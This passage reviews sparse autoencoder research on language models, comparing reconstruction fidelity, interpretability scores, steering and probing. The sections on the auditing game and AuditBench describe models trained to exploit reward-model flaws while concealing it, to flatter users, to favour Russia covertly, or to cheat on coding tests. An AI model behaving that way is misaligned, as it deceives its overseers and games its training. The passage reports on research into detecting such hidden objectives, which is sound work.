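It depends on what the researcher changed to raise the fidelity. An SAE can reconstruct better because it has more latents, because more of them fire on each token, or because its design is different, and each of these affects the other scores differently. Karvonen and colleagues varied all three on Gemma-2-2B and found these patterns:

| Change | Fidelity | Automated interpretability | Absorption | Other scores |
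| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More latents | Better | Better | Worse for most designs | SCR worse for most designs; sparse probing changes little |
| Higher L0 | Better | Often worse | Better | RAVEL and TPP better; sparse probing and SCR sometimes best at a moderate L0 |
| Matryoshka instead of BatchTopK | Slightly worse | – | Better | RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP better |
| P-annealing instead of Gated | Worse | – | Better | – |
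| ReLU instead of a newer design | Worse | – | Worse | RAVEL, SCR and TPP worse |

(A dash means that they don't single out a difference.)

A single correlation between fidelity and automated interpretability across many SAEs would therefore be hard to interpret. It would probably be positive if the SAEs differed mostly in width and negative if they differed mostly in L0.

Longer training comes closest to improving all the scores at once, as in Chanin's training runs. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs at several points in a 500-million-token training run, and most of the improvement in many metrics came within the first 50 million tokens.

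### More latents

Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 generally raised both loss recovered and automated interpretability for all seven designs. It also made absorption worse for all seven, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents, which they tested at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wider SAEs consistently did better on loss recovered and automated interpretability, and worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

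Feature splitting could explain both trends. Splitting produces narrower latents that are easy to describe, and their extra directions reduce the reconstruction error. But it also spreads a general concept over more latents, which can absorb it.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the SCR test with between 5 and 500 latents removed, and most designs still did worse at the larger width. They were checking whether SCR fell simply because the test removes a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller fraction of a wider SAE.

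The rise in automated interpretability scores is harder to interpret. Part of it may occur because the test's minimum score is higher for SAEs whose latents fire rarely. Widening an SAE also adds many rare, narrow latents, so the unweighted average can rise even if the latents that contribute most to reconstruction are no easier to understand.

Sparse probing results give little support to the idea that wider SAEs match known concepts better. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores fell within a narrow range across widths. Chanin compared two SAEs from Gemma Scope, and the wider one didn't score higher.

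An SAE's layer can matter more than its width. In Gemma Scope, sparse probing scores rose at later layers, and unlearning scores were close to zero at the last layer tested in each model, regardless of SAE width. A researcher comparing SAEs from different layers could mistake an effect of the layer for an effect of better reconstruction.

### More active latents

Raising L0 improves reconstruction because the SAE can use more directions on each token. It also reduces absorption, because the SAE no longer has to leave a general latent inactive to make room for another one. But it often makes individual latents harder to describe.

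Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, give figures for two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M. They measured fidelity by the increase in the model's next-token loss with the SAE in place. Raising L0 from 32 to 64 had these effects:

| Measure | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in the model's loss | 1.10% | 0.79% |
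| Fuzzing accuracy | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| Simulation score | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The damage to the model fell by more than a quarter, while the fuzzing and detection scores fell by about three points each, on tests where guessing gives 50%. The simulation score rose slightly, but it was based on only 50 latents, compared with 500 for the other scores.

The fall probably occurs because a TopK SAE with a larger k also keeps weaker activations, whose meaning is often less clear.

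Principal component analysis is the extreme case, since it reconstructs perfectly but has an L0 of about 2,300 on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues found that its automated interpretability score was well below those of Gemma Scope's SAEs.

RAVEL and TPP did best at an L0 above 400, far outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when few latents can be active, each one has to represent several concepts, which fits the synthetic experiments on mixing. For RAVEL, the better reconstruction at high L0 may also raise the score by itself.

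They suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise between metrics. Someone who cares only about reading latents, or only about editing them, would have reason to choose a value outside that range.

### A different design

At an L0 below 100, the designs differed clearly in fidelity. BatchTopK was best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences shrank, but P-annealing and ReLU still had lower fidelity than the others.

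Fidelity is only a partial guide to the other scores. ReLU SAEs ranked last among the designs on reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 did best at one-latent probing.

Higher in the rankings, the order on fidelity differs from the order on the other scores. Matryoshka was fifth of seven on fidelity but first on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, at least for an L0 between about 40 and 200. Its lead on absorption and SCR was 30–40%. P-annealing consistently beat Gated on absorption, although Gated had better reconstruction.

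The way Matryoshka SAEs are trained explains why these two properties separate. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the nested groups:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. In the earlier example, 2% of tokens were about pigs. Suppose the smallest group has a latent for "mammal" but none for "pig", and both features have length 1 and are at right angles. On a pig token, the small group misses the pig direction, so its squared error is 1. If the "mammal" latent also stopped firing on pigs, the error would be 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the small group's error on 2% of tokens, or 0.02 on average, so training has a reason to avoid it.

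This SAE's latents are better because "mammal" and "pig" both fire on pig tokens, but this also makes its full reconstruction slightly worse. At a fixed L0, firing both leaves one fewer active latent for other features than an ordinary SAE would have.

Some of these results may not carry over to other models. On Pythia-160M, the fidelity results were consistent with those on Gemma, but the metrics that rely on labelled concepts showed substantially different patterns, and Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker knowledge.

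### Leaving out SCR and TPP

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, but most of these findings don't depend on them. Wider SAEs score better on fidelity and automated interpretability and worse on absorption. A higher L0 improves fidelity, absorption and RAVEL but often lowers automated interpretability. Matryoshka leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing despite its lower fidelity. Its lead on RAVEL is particularly informative because RAVEL penalises reconstruction errors, and Matryoshka makes more of them.

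Karvonen and colleagues' claim that Matryoshka is the only design whose disentanglement improves with width loses its main support, since the improvement they describe is in SCR. On absorption, Matryoshka got slightly worse as it got wider, though by less than the other designs. ReLU also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although from a much lower starting point.

The remaining evidence relies heavily on absorption scores, which are also uncertain. Chanin left absorption out of his audit because it is meant to detect one specific failure, not to measure quality in general, so his results don't show how noisy the scores are. SAEBench also measures absorption only on first-letter tasks. But the differences are large and in the direction that the theory of absorption predicts.

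### Skip transcoders

Width, L0 and design all change the latents directly. A cleaner test would improve reconstruction without changing the rest of the setup. Paulo and colleagues come close to this with a variant of the transcoder.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. An SAE trained on the output of a feedforward layer (one of the main components of a language model) takes that output and reconstructs it. A transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output, so its latents have to describe what the layer does. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear route from input to output:

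$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The linear part of the layer's work can go through $W_{\text{skip}}$, which leaves the latents free to represent the rest.

Paulo and colleagues trained all three on Pythia-160M with about 33,000 latents:

| Type | L0 | Increase in the model's loss | Fuzzing | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 32 | 1.10% | 74.6% | 70.2% |
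| Transcoder | 32 | 1.23% | 85.4% | 78.7% |
| Skip transcoder | 32 | 0.73% | 86.4% | 80.9% |
| SAE | 64 | 0.79% | 71.8% | 67.2% |
| Transcoder | 64 | 1.46% | 83.7% | 77.5% |
| Skip transcoder | 64 | 0.59% | 86.9% | 81.1% |

Going from an SAE to a transcoder raised the fuzzing score by 11 or 12 points, but it damaged the model slightly more at an L0 of 32 and much more at 64. Adding the skip connection then cut the damage by 41% at an L0 of 32 and 60% at 64, but raised fuzzing by only 1.0 and 3.2 points. So nearly all of the gain in legibility came from changing the target, which did not improve fidelity.

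Paulo and colleagues describe the skip connection as having no effect on interpretability, which is reasonable at an L0 of 32. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two averages of 500 latents has a standard error of about 0.95, so a gain of 1.0 could easily be chance. The gain of 3.2 at an L0 of 64 would be harder to dismiss, but the ordinary transcoder there looks odd because it damaged the model more than the one at 32, despite having twice as many active latents. If something went wrong in that run, the comparison exaggerates the skip connection's effect.

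The comparison on larger models covers only SAEs and skip transcoders, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. On Gemma-2-2B, skip transcoders reduced the damage from 1.60% to 0.53% and raised the fuzzing score from 80.5% to 84.6%. On Llama-3.2-1B, they reduced the damage from 1.50% to 1.00% and raised the fuzzing score from 77.2% to 85.7%. Fidelity therefore improved more on Gemma, even though legibility improved more on Llama.

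Absorption scores were similar for SAEs and transcoders, though noisy. Sparse probing scores were also similar, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. How often latents fire is unlikely to explain the results, since Paulo and colleagues found no significant difference in this between SAEs and skip transcoders.

A skip transcoder's lower error also doesn't mean that people can explain correspondingly more of the layer. Part of its output comes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ instead of the latents, so someone who understood every latent would still not understand that part. Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of that matrix to future work.

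### Binary latents

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, instead gave up some fidelity in the hope of clearer latents. They were worried that the exact strength of a latent's activation can carry hidden information. In one of their examples, a latent fires strongly in the documentation of Python code and weakly in all sorts of unrelated text. To prevent this, they allowed each latent only two values, 0 and 1.

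They tested the idea mainly on skip transcoders for SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model. As expected, the binary versions reconstructed worse and degraded the model's predictions more, but their latents seemed easier to understand. On fuzzing, the average F1 score for binary latents was at least as high as for ordinary ones at every layer and L0 tested.

The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fires. Some binary latents fired extremely often. One fired on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%. The very frequent latents tended to be uninterpretable.

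A few very common latents with low F1 scores can pull the average weighted by firings well below the ordinary average. Suppose 32 latents fire on each token. Forty common latents each fire on 40% of tokens and have an F1 score of 0.6, so they account for 16 of the 32 firings. The other 16 come from 32,000 rare latents with an F1 score of 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.90 because the common latents are only about 0.1% of the total. Weighting each latent by how often it fires gives 0.75, which better describes what a person would find when trying to explain a typical token.

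Quirke and colleagues suggest that information once carried by weak activations moved into the very frequent latents. If so, binary latents rearranged the uninterpretable part without removing any of it. They advise against using binary latents for most purposes.

Their results for a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, point the other way:

| F1 score | Binary | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
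| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here binary latents stayed ahead even with weighting, and their lead on fuzzing grew. These figures come from a single training run, while the smaller model's are averages of three. The weighted and unweighted detection scores for ordinary latents are also identical, which is a little suspicious. Still, the negative conclusion depends on the smaller model and may not hold in general.

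The sparse probing results are also unclear, because the paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, binary latents did worse than ordinary ones before fine-tuning, but in the table they did better at three of the four layers tested, for example 66.9% against 60.3% at layer 9.

Quirke and colleagues also examined individual latents within one binary skip transcoder. They sorted the latents by fuzzing score, divided them into groups that fired about equally often, and measured how much the model's loss increased when they switched off each group in turn. The loss rose more for the two groups with very high scores than for the rest, but among the other groups the increase was unrelated to how legible the latents were. So, at least in this transcoder, improving the latents that matter most for fidelity wouldn't particularly improve the ones that people can read.

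### SAEs for one subject

A third way to raise fidelity is to train the SAE on a narrower range of text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs only on medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same widths. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every L0 and also had higher loss recovered.

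O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation. If the map predicts the error well, the SAE has probably missed features that are simple directions it could have represented. The medical SAEs had smaller and less predictable errors, which suggests that they had found more of the directions that matter for medical text.

They report that automated interpretability scores were higher as well, so here fidelity and legibility appear to rise together. But the comparison favours the medical SAEs in several ways:

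- The whole dataset has about 50 million tokens. Training used 49 million of them and the interpretability test also used 49 million, so the two must overlap almost completely.
- Gemma Scope's latents have to cover every subject, and the test used only medical text. A latent for French poetry had no chance to show how clear it is.
- The test included only latents with at least 250 examples. In medical text, many of the Gemma Scope latents that fire this often will be for common words.

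In the published examples, the medical SAE's latents include "infectious mononucleosis" and "femur in orthopedic injuries", while Gemma Scope's include "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The ten medical examples and the nine from Gemma Scope have the same average F1 score, 0.95. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show that the two SAEs are equally legible overall, but they do show that a latent for "often" can be as legible as one for a disease. A doctor would still find the disease latent more useful, and this usefulness is probably the medical SAE's real advantage.

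The abstract also says that human evaluations support the results, but the paper doesn't describe how they were done. The experiment is good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct a narrow subject better with the same number of latents, but much weaker evidence that the better reconstruction made the latents clearer.

### Fidelity and true features

All these comparisons use imperfect measures of the latents. With synthetic data, researchers can compare fidelity directly with how well an SAE recovers the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for five SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, with L0s from 15 to 45 and five random seeds for each.

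Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, by both MCC and F1, even though they explained relatively little of the variance. They did less well at low L0, apparently because many of their latents died. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were similar on both fidelity and recovery. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but poor MCC and F1.

Matching pursuit differs from other designs in how it chooses the active latents. An ordinary encoder calculates all the latents' values at once. Matching pursuit works in steps:

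1. Find the latent whose decoder direction best fits the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution, which leaves a remainder.
3. Find the latent that best fits the remainder, and subtract its contribution too.
4. Continue until the budget of latents is used up.

This should help, since each choice takes account of the ones before it. But it also lets the SAE pick latents that merely happen to fit what is left over. Suppose the 4,096 latents have random directions unrelated to the remainder. In 1,536 dimensions, the closest latent will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with the remainder, and using it removes about 1% of the remaining squared error. In 256 dimensions, directions are more crowded, so the closest similarity is about 0.23 and an equally meaningless choice removes about 5%.

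Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this effect when they varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 with the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more and the problem gets harder. The other designs then explained less of the variance, as expected. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, while their MCC and F1 scores, which measure the quality of the latents, fell.

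Both of the main results have parallels in real language models. Karvonen and colleagues also found weaker reconstruction and better latents in Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier work by Chanin in which matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed a language model's activations well but did poorly on SAEBench. The ranking of the designs also stayed the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how strongly features correlate, how often they fire and how deep the hierarchy goes, so it is unlikely to depend on one particular choice of settings.

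In the synthetic data, a higher L0 makes each latent catch more of the cases in which its true feature is present, but also fire more often when the feature is absent. Fidelity measures only the total error, so it doesn't distinguish an SAE that fires too rarely from one that fires too often. Someone using a latent to search for rare, serious cases might accept the false alarms, while someone trying to name the latent would probably prefer fewer.

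Finally, fidelity can rise without any change to the SAE's design or size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features more strongly correlated, the SAEs explained more of the variance but had slightly lower F1 scores, probably because the SAEs mixed features that occur together. So if an SAE explains more variance at one layer of a model than at another, its latents aren't necessarily closer to the model's features there.

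## Do better scores mean features that people and programs can use?

People want SAEs for tasks such as finding a problem in a language model or changing how it behaves. To learn whether better reconstruction helps, a researcher would have to compare SAEs of different fidelity and measure how well someone does these tasks with each. Two studies varied fidelity and asked people to rate the latents, but a latent that people rate as clear may not be useful to them. Other studies measured use, but they compared SAEs by legibility or with other tools.

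### Human ratings of Gated and JumpReLU latents

Gated SAEs need about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for the same fidelity. If better reconstruction makes latents clearer, people should find Gated latents easier to explain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven people rate 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters saw the latents in random order, without knowing which SAE each came from. They judged whether an explanation fitted the text that activated the latent, especially the strongest examples, and answered "Yes" (2 points), "Maybe" (1) or "No" (0).

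The analysis paired each Gated latent with a ReLU latent that the same person had rated from the same part of the same model. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This gain is equivalent to 13 in every 100 latents moving up by one answer. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.06, and a 95% interval would extend slightly below zero. The intervals for the two models were similar, from −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma.

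Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated latents are at least comparable to ReLU latents. That seems right, and the data slightly favor Gated. But the SAEs differed in more than fidelity. The ReLU SAEs had 50% more latents, to make up for the extra compute that Gated SAEs need in training. The pairs matched on model, layer, site and rater, but not on L0, so a difference in sparsity could have affected the ratings.

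Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar study for JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B. The 81 SAEs covered three designs (JumpReLU, TopK and Gated), three layers, three sites within each layer, and L0s near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, giving 405 ratings, or 135 per design. This time the raters saw examples from the latent's whole activation range and decided whether the latent mostly had a single meaning. They gave similar answers for all three designs, although JumpReLU reconstructed better than Gated at every L0.

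With 135 ratings per design, the margin of error on the difference between two designs would be about 12 percentage points if about half the answers were "Yes". The study is therefore evidence against a large gain in clarity, but it could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in the Gated study.

A random sample also gives little information about the latents that fire most often. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the 131,000 latents in an SAE, so a sample of 135 would probably contain none. But 79 such latents (0.06% of 131,000) would account for at least 8 of the active latents on an average token.

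Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used a language model to score 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The average score was slightly higher for JumpReLU SAEs than for Gated ones, but scores varied much more within each design than between designs. The language model made its predictions on the same text it had used to write the descriptions, so the scores don't show how well the descriptions apply to new text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how closely either kind of rating tracks what makes an SAE useful.

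### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave people a task with a known answer. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, as a stand-in for human judgement. Invented documents in the training data described 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The language model learned to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

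Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to training data in which one document in 10,000 was about the flaws, and finding those documents was the key step:

| Team | Allowed to use | How it found the documents | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model weights, data, SAEs | A latent for flaws in reward models | 1.5 | 1.5 |
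| 2 | Model weights, data, SAEs | Latents, and replies with a prewritten opening | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and data, but no SAEs | Replies with a prewritten opening, and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Didn't find them | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1 was a single researcher, who gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents activated. One latent responded to text about flaws in reward models, and its examples led the researcher directly to the invented documents.

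This result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks, because the teams weren't independent. Marks and colleagues had planned a single SAE team, but one member in New York found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others in California had woken up, so the organisers split the team in two. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest individual time from a larger group, and Team 2 is the rest of that group. This biases comparisons with Team 3 in favour of SAEs for Team 1 and against them for Team 2. Team 4's failure isn't evidence for SAEs, because Team 3 succeeded without them.

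Marks and colleagues later checked whether semantic search, a simpler tool, could have replaced the SAE. Semantic search uses a small network to turn the query and each document into vectors, then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. With Team 1's sentence as the query, it would have found the same kind of documents, but on some other prompts only the SAE worked.

Team 2's route would be harder to replace with a search. The team found a latent that fired when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and then looked at latents with similar decoder directions. One of these responded to text in brackets, and the team used it to find 44 training examples, out of about 70,000, in which the organisers had accidentally left some hidden reasoning. The team used what it learned to draw out more odd behaviour, listed that behaviour in a prompt,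 and found that the latent for reward-model flaws was the eighth most active.

Team 1 needed only an SAE latent that fired on the right text, so its method could have worked even if the reconstructions were useless. Team 2 also needed decoder directions that put related latents near each other. This evidence comes from one model and a handful of people, and nobody repeated the search with a better or worse SAE.

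### Giving the tools to an AI investigator

People can play this kind of game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the investigator did 16 runs per version with each tool.

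The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a second language model wrote many different fragments of text and the model under investigation continued them. The tool didn't use the model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target.

SAEs did help in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe. On one of the versions with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the success rate rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 with SAEs. The active latents were about AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance in a single version, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose this one from a set of 56 as an illustration. Three other tools, including an activation oracle (a language model trained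 to describe activations in words), did better on the same version, with 14 or 15 successes.

Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but didn't use it. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a close clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the behaviour.

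These results are less favourable to SAEs than the auditing game was, and the set-up may explain part of the difference. The investigator got a filtered list of latents that fired on 50 fixed prompts. It couldn't choose its own inputs to the SAE or trace a latent to the training documents, both of which Team 1 had done. The SAE also came from the original Llama model, so it may have lacked latents for anything the later training added. On the versions that were hardest to audit, no tool, including the SAE, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. AuditBench used only one SAE, so its results don't show whether a more accurate one would have done better.

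### Interpretability scores and steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. To steer with a latent, a researcher replaces the activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m\, d$$

where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, $m$ is a typical scale such as the latent's highest activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the direction of a "cake" latent should make the model bring up cake.

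Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are better for this. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,000 latents each, covering three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs and six L0s. For each SAE they steered with 100 latents on ten ordinary instructions, using five instructions to choose $\alpha$ and five to measure the result. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

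$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. An answer that talks fluently about cake but ignores the instruction scores 0, because any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Take any two SAEs. They agree if the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better, and disagree if it steers worse. Leaving ties aside, tau is

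$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so it is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs, and tau was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that about 65% of pairs agreed. Someone who picked the more legible of two SAEs would get the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

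The association was stronger in sparser SAEs:

| L0 | Tau | Pairs that agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row has only 15 SAEs, and only the result at an L0 of 50 is statistically significant. Still, most published SAEs have an L0 between 20 and 200, so the overall figure of 0.298 may understate the association for the SAEs people normally use.

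The association may also be overstated, because each row mixes SAEs from three models. SAEs on Qwen steered better on average than those on either Gemma model. If they also had higher interpretability scores, the rankings would agree even if legibility made no difference within a model. Wang and colleagues also report tau for each model separately (0.22, 0.46 and 0.31), but those groups mix L0s from 50 to 820, so none of their groups holds both the model and L0 fixed.

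The scores are also averages over an SAE's latents, so they don't show whether an SAE's more legible latents are better for steering. Wang and colleagues didn't compare fidelity with steering, although the 90 SAEs had such different L0s that they must have differed a lot in fidelity.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE with good scores is of little practical use if a simpler method does the same job better. Wang and colleagues took their steering test from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and others that compared SAEs with other methods on the two Gemma models. SAEs weren't competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. The best methods for detecting a concept included taking the difference between the average activations with and without it.

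The comparison favours the other methods in one respect, because they start from a named concept or labelled examples, while an SAE learns its latents without either. But anyone who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept, such as cake, already knows what the concept is and can write a prompt about it.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for situations, such as poor data, in which SAEs might help a probe. They tried small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Their 113 datasets are now part of SAEBench's second probing test.

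SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but with so many datasets, a few wins could be luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to pick the most promising probe for each dataset, first from ordinary methods alone and then from ordinary methods plus SAE probes. Adding the SAE probes did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed useful for finding mislabelled data and accidental patterns in a dataset, but ordinary probes could do much the same.

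In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which included several of the researchers who had designed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, also published negative results. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on a different kind of request. Ordinary probes still worked almost perfectly, but probes on a few SAE latents did clearly worse. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

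DeepMind trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and this probe also did worse on the new kind of request. The SAE had therefore lost some information about harmful intent. Better reconstruction might restore that information, but in this test it could at most make the probe as good as one trained on the original activations.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

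Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied in 2025 that SAEs steer badly mainly because researchers choose the wrong latents. People usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, which may be only weakly related to its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues scored latents by that effect instead. They reported that steering improved two- to threefold when they removed latents with low scores, and concluded that with this selection SAEs could compete with supervised methods.

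Wang and colleagues tried this output score on their own SAEs, along with a new method that measures how much a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

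Choosing latents by output score raised the steering scores by 71–80%. That is less than Arad and colleagues reported, but it supports their main point. Choosing by change in confidence did better still. Wang and colleagues report that its average advantage over the output score was 52.5%, but the averages in the table imply about 30%. They may have averaged the percentages for individual SAEs, which can give a larger number. They also tried several subsets of latents and kept the one that steered best for each SAE, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

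The highest score in the table is only 0.399 out of 2. The table compares ways of using an SAE but doesn't include prompting, so it can't show that well-chosen latents would beat a prompt.

Wang and colleagues also say that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection, but their tau of −0.069 compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. The two measures can rank SAEs in opposite orders. If selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's from 0.20 to 0.40, the more interpretable SAE still steers better, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. An SAE that starts with a high score has less room for a large percentage gain, so a tau near zero is compatible with more interpretable SAEs still steering better after selection.

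Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why the usual ways of finding latents can mislead. Researchers often look for latents whose activation rises and falls with some behaviour, then switch those latents off or steer with them. Suppose a "Turkey" latent and a "language" latent always rise and fall together on the test prompts, but only the "language" latent affects the model's answer. A probe on either latent would predict the answer equally well. A researcher who saw only activations and answers couldn't distinguish this model from one in which only the "Turkey" latent matters. But editing the "Turkey" latent would change the answer a great deal in the second model and not at all in the first.

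A researcher who has the model can find out by computing a gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation. If $H$ is the activation, $F$ is the log-probability of the answer and $\Delta(H)$ is the planned edit, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

which takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between this quantity and a probe's prediction has exactly three parts:

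- The probe gives the latent credit for other things that vary along with it but that the edit leaves alone, as with "Turkey" and "language".
- The output may respond to the activation along a curve, so that the slope across many prompts differs from the slope at any one prompt.
- The size of the edit may vary with the model's sensitivity. This can happen when a researcher switches off a latent that rarely fires, since the edit is then zero on most prompts.

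Guo and colleagues measured the gap on SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The probe typically predicted an effect tens to hundreds of times larger than the gradient did, and the gradient's prediction closely matched the actual effect of steering by a small amount. When they switched off single latents, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases. The probe was correct in 17–35% of cases, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because the probe uses only the last token and so predicts no change for latents that fire earlier.

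In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that the activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but it fits the overall pattern.

This supports Arad and colleagues' advice to choose latents by their effect on the output. But the gradient is most accurate for small edits, and using it to find latents with large effects doesn't show that people can understand them.

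### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Another reply is that most of these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are weak at acting on concepts people already know but powerful for discovering ones they don't. This fits the negative results well, since AxBench used concepts named in advance, and Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team had labels for theirs. People can write a prompt if they can name a concept, or train a probe if they have labels. If they have neither, they can still use an SAE to get a list of possible concepts to examine.

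The auditing studies are a fair test of this reply, because the auditors didn't know what they were looking for. In Marks and colleagues' game, both SAE teams found the hidden objective through SAE latents, and Team 1 did so with a very vague prompt. But Team 3 found it without an SAE, and semantic search would also have worked with Team 1's prompt. In AuditBench, SAEs helped much less than tools that only sample text from the model.

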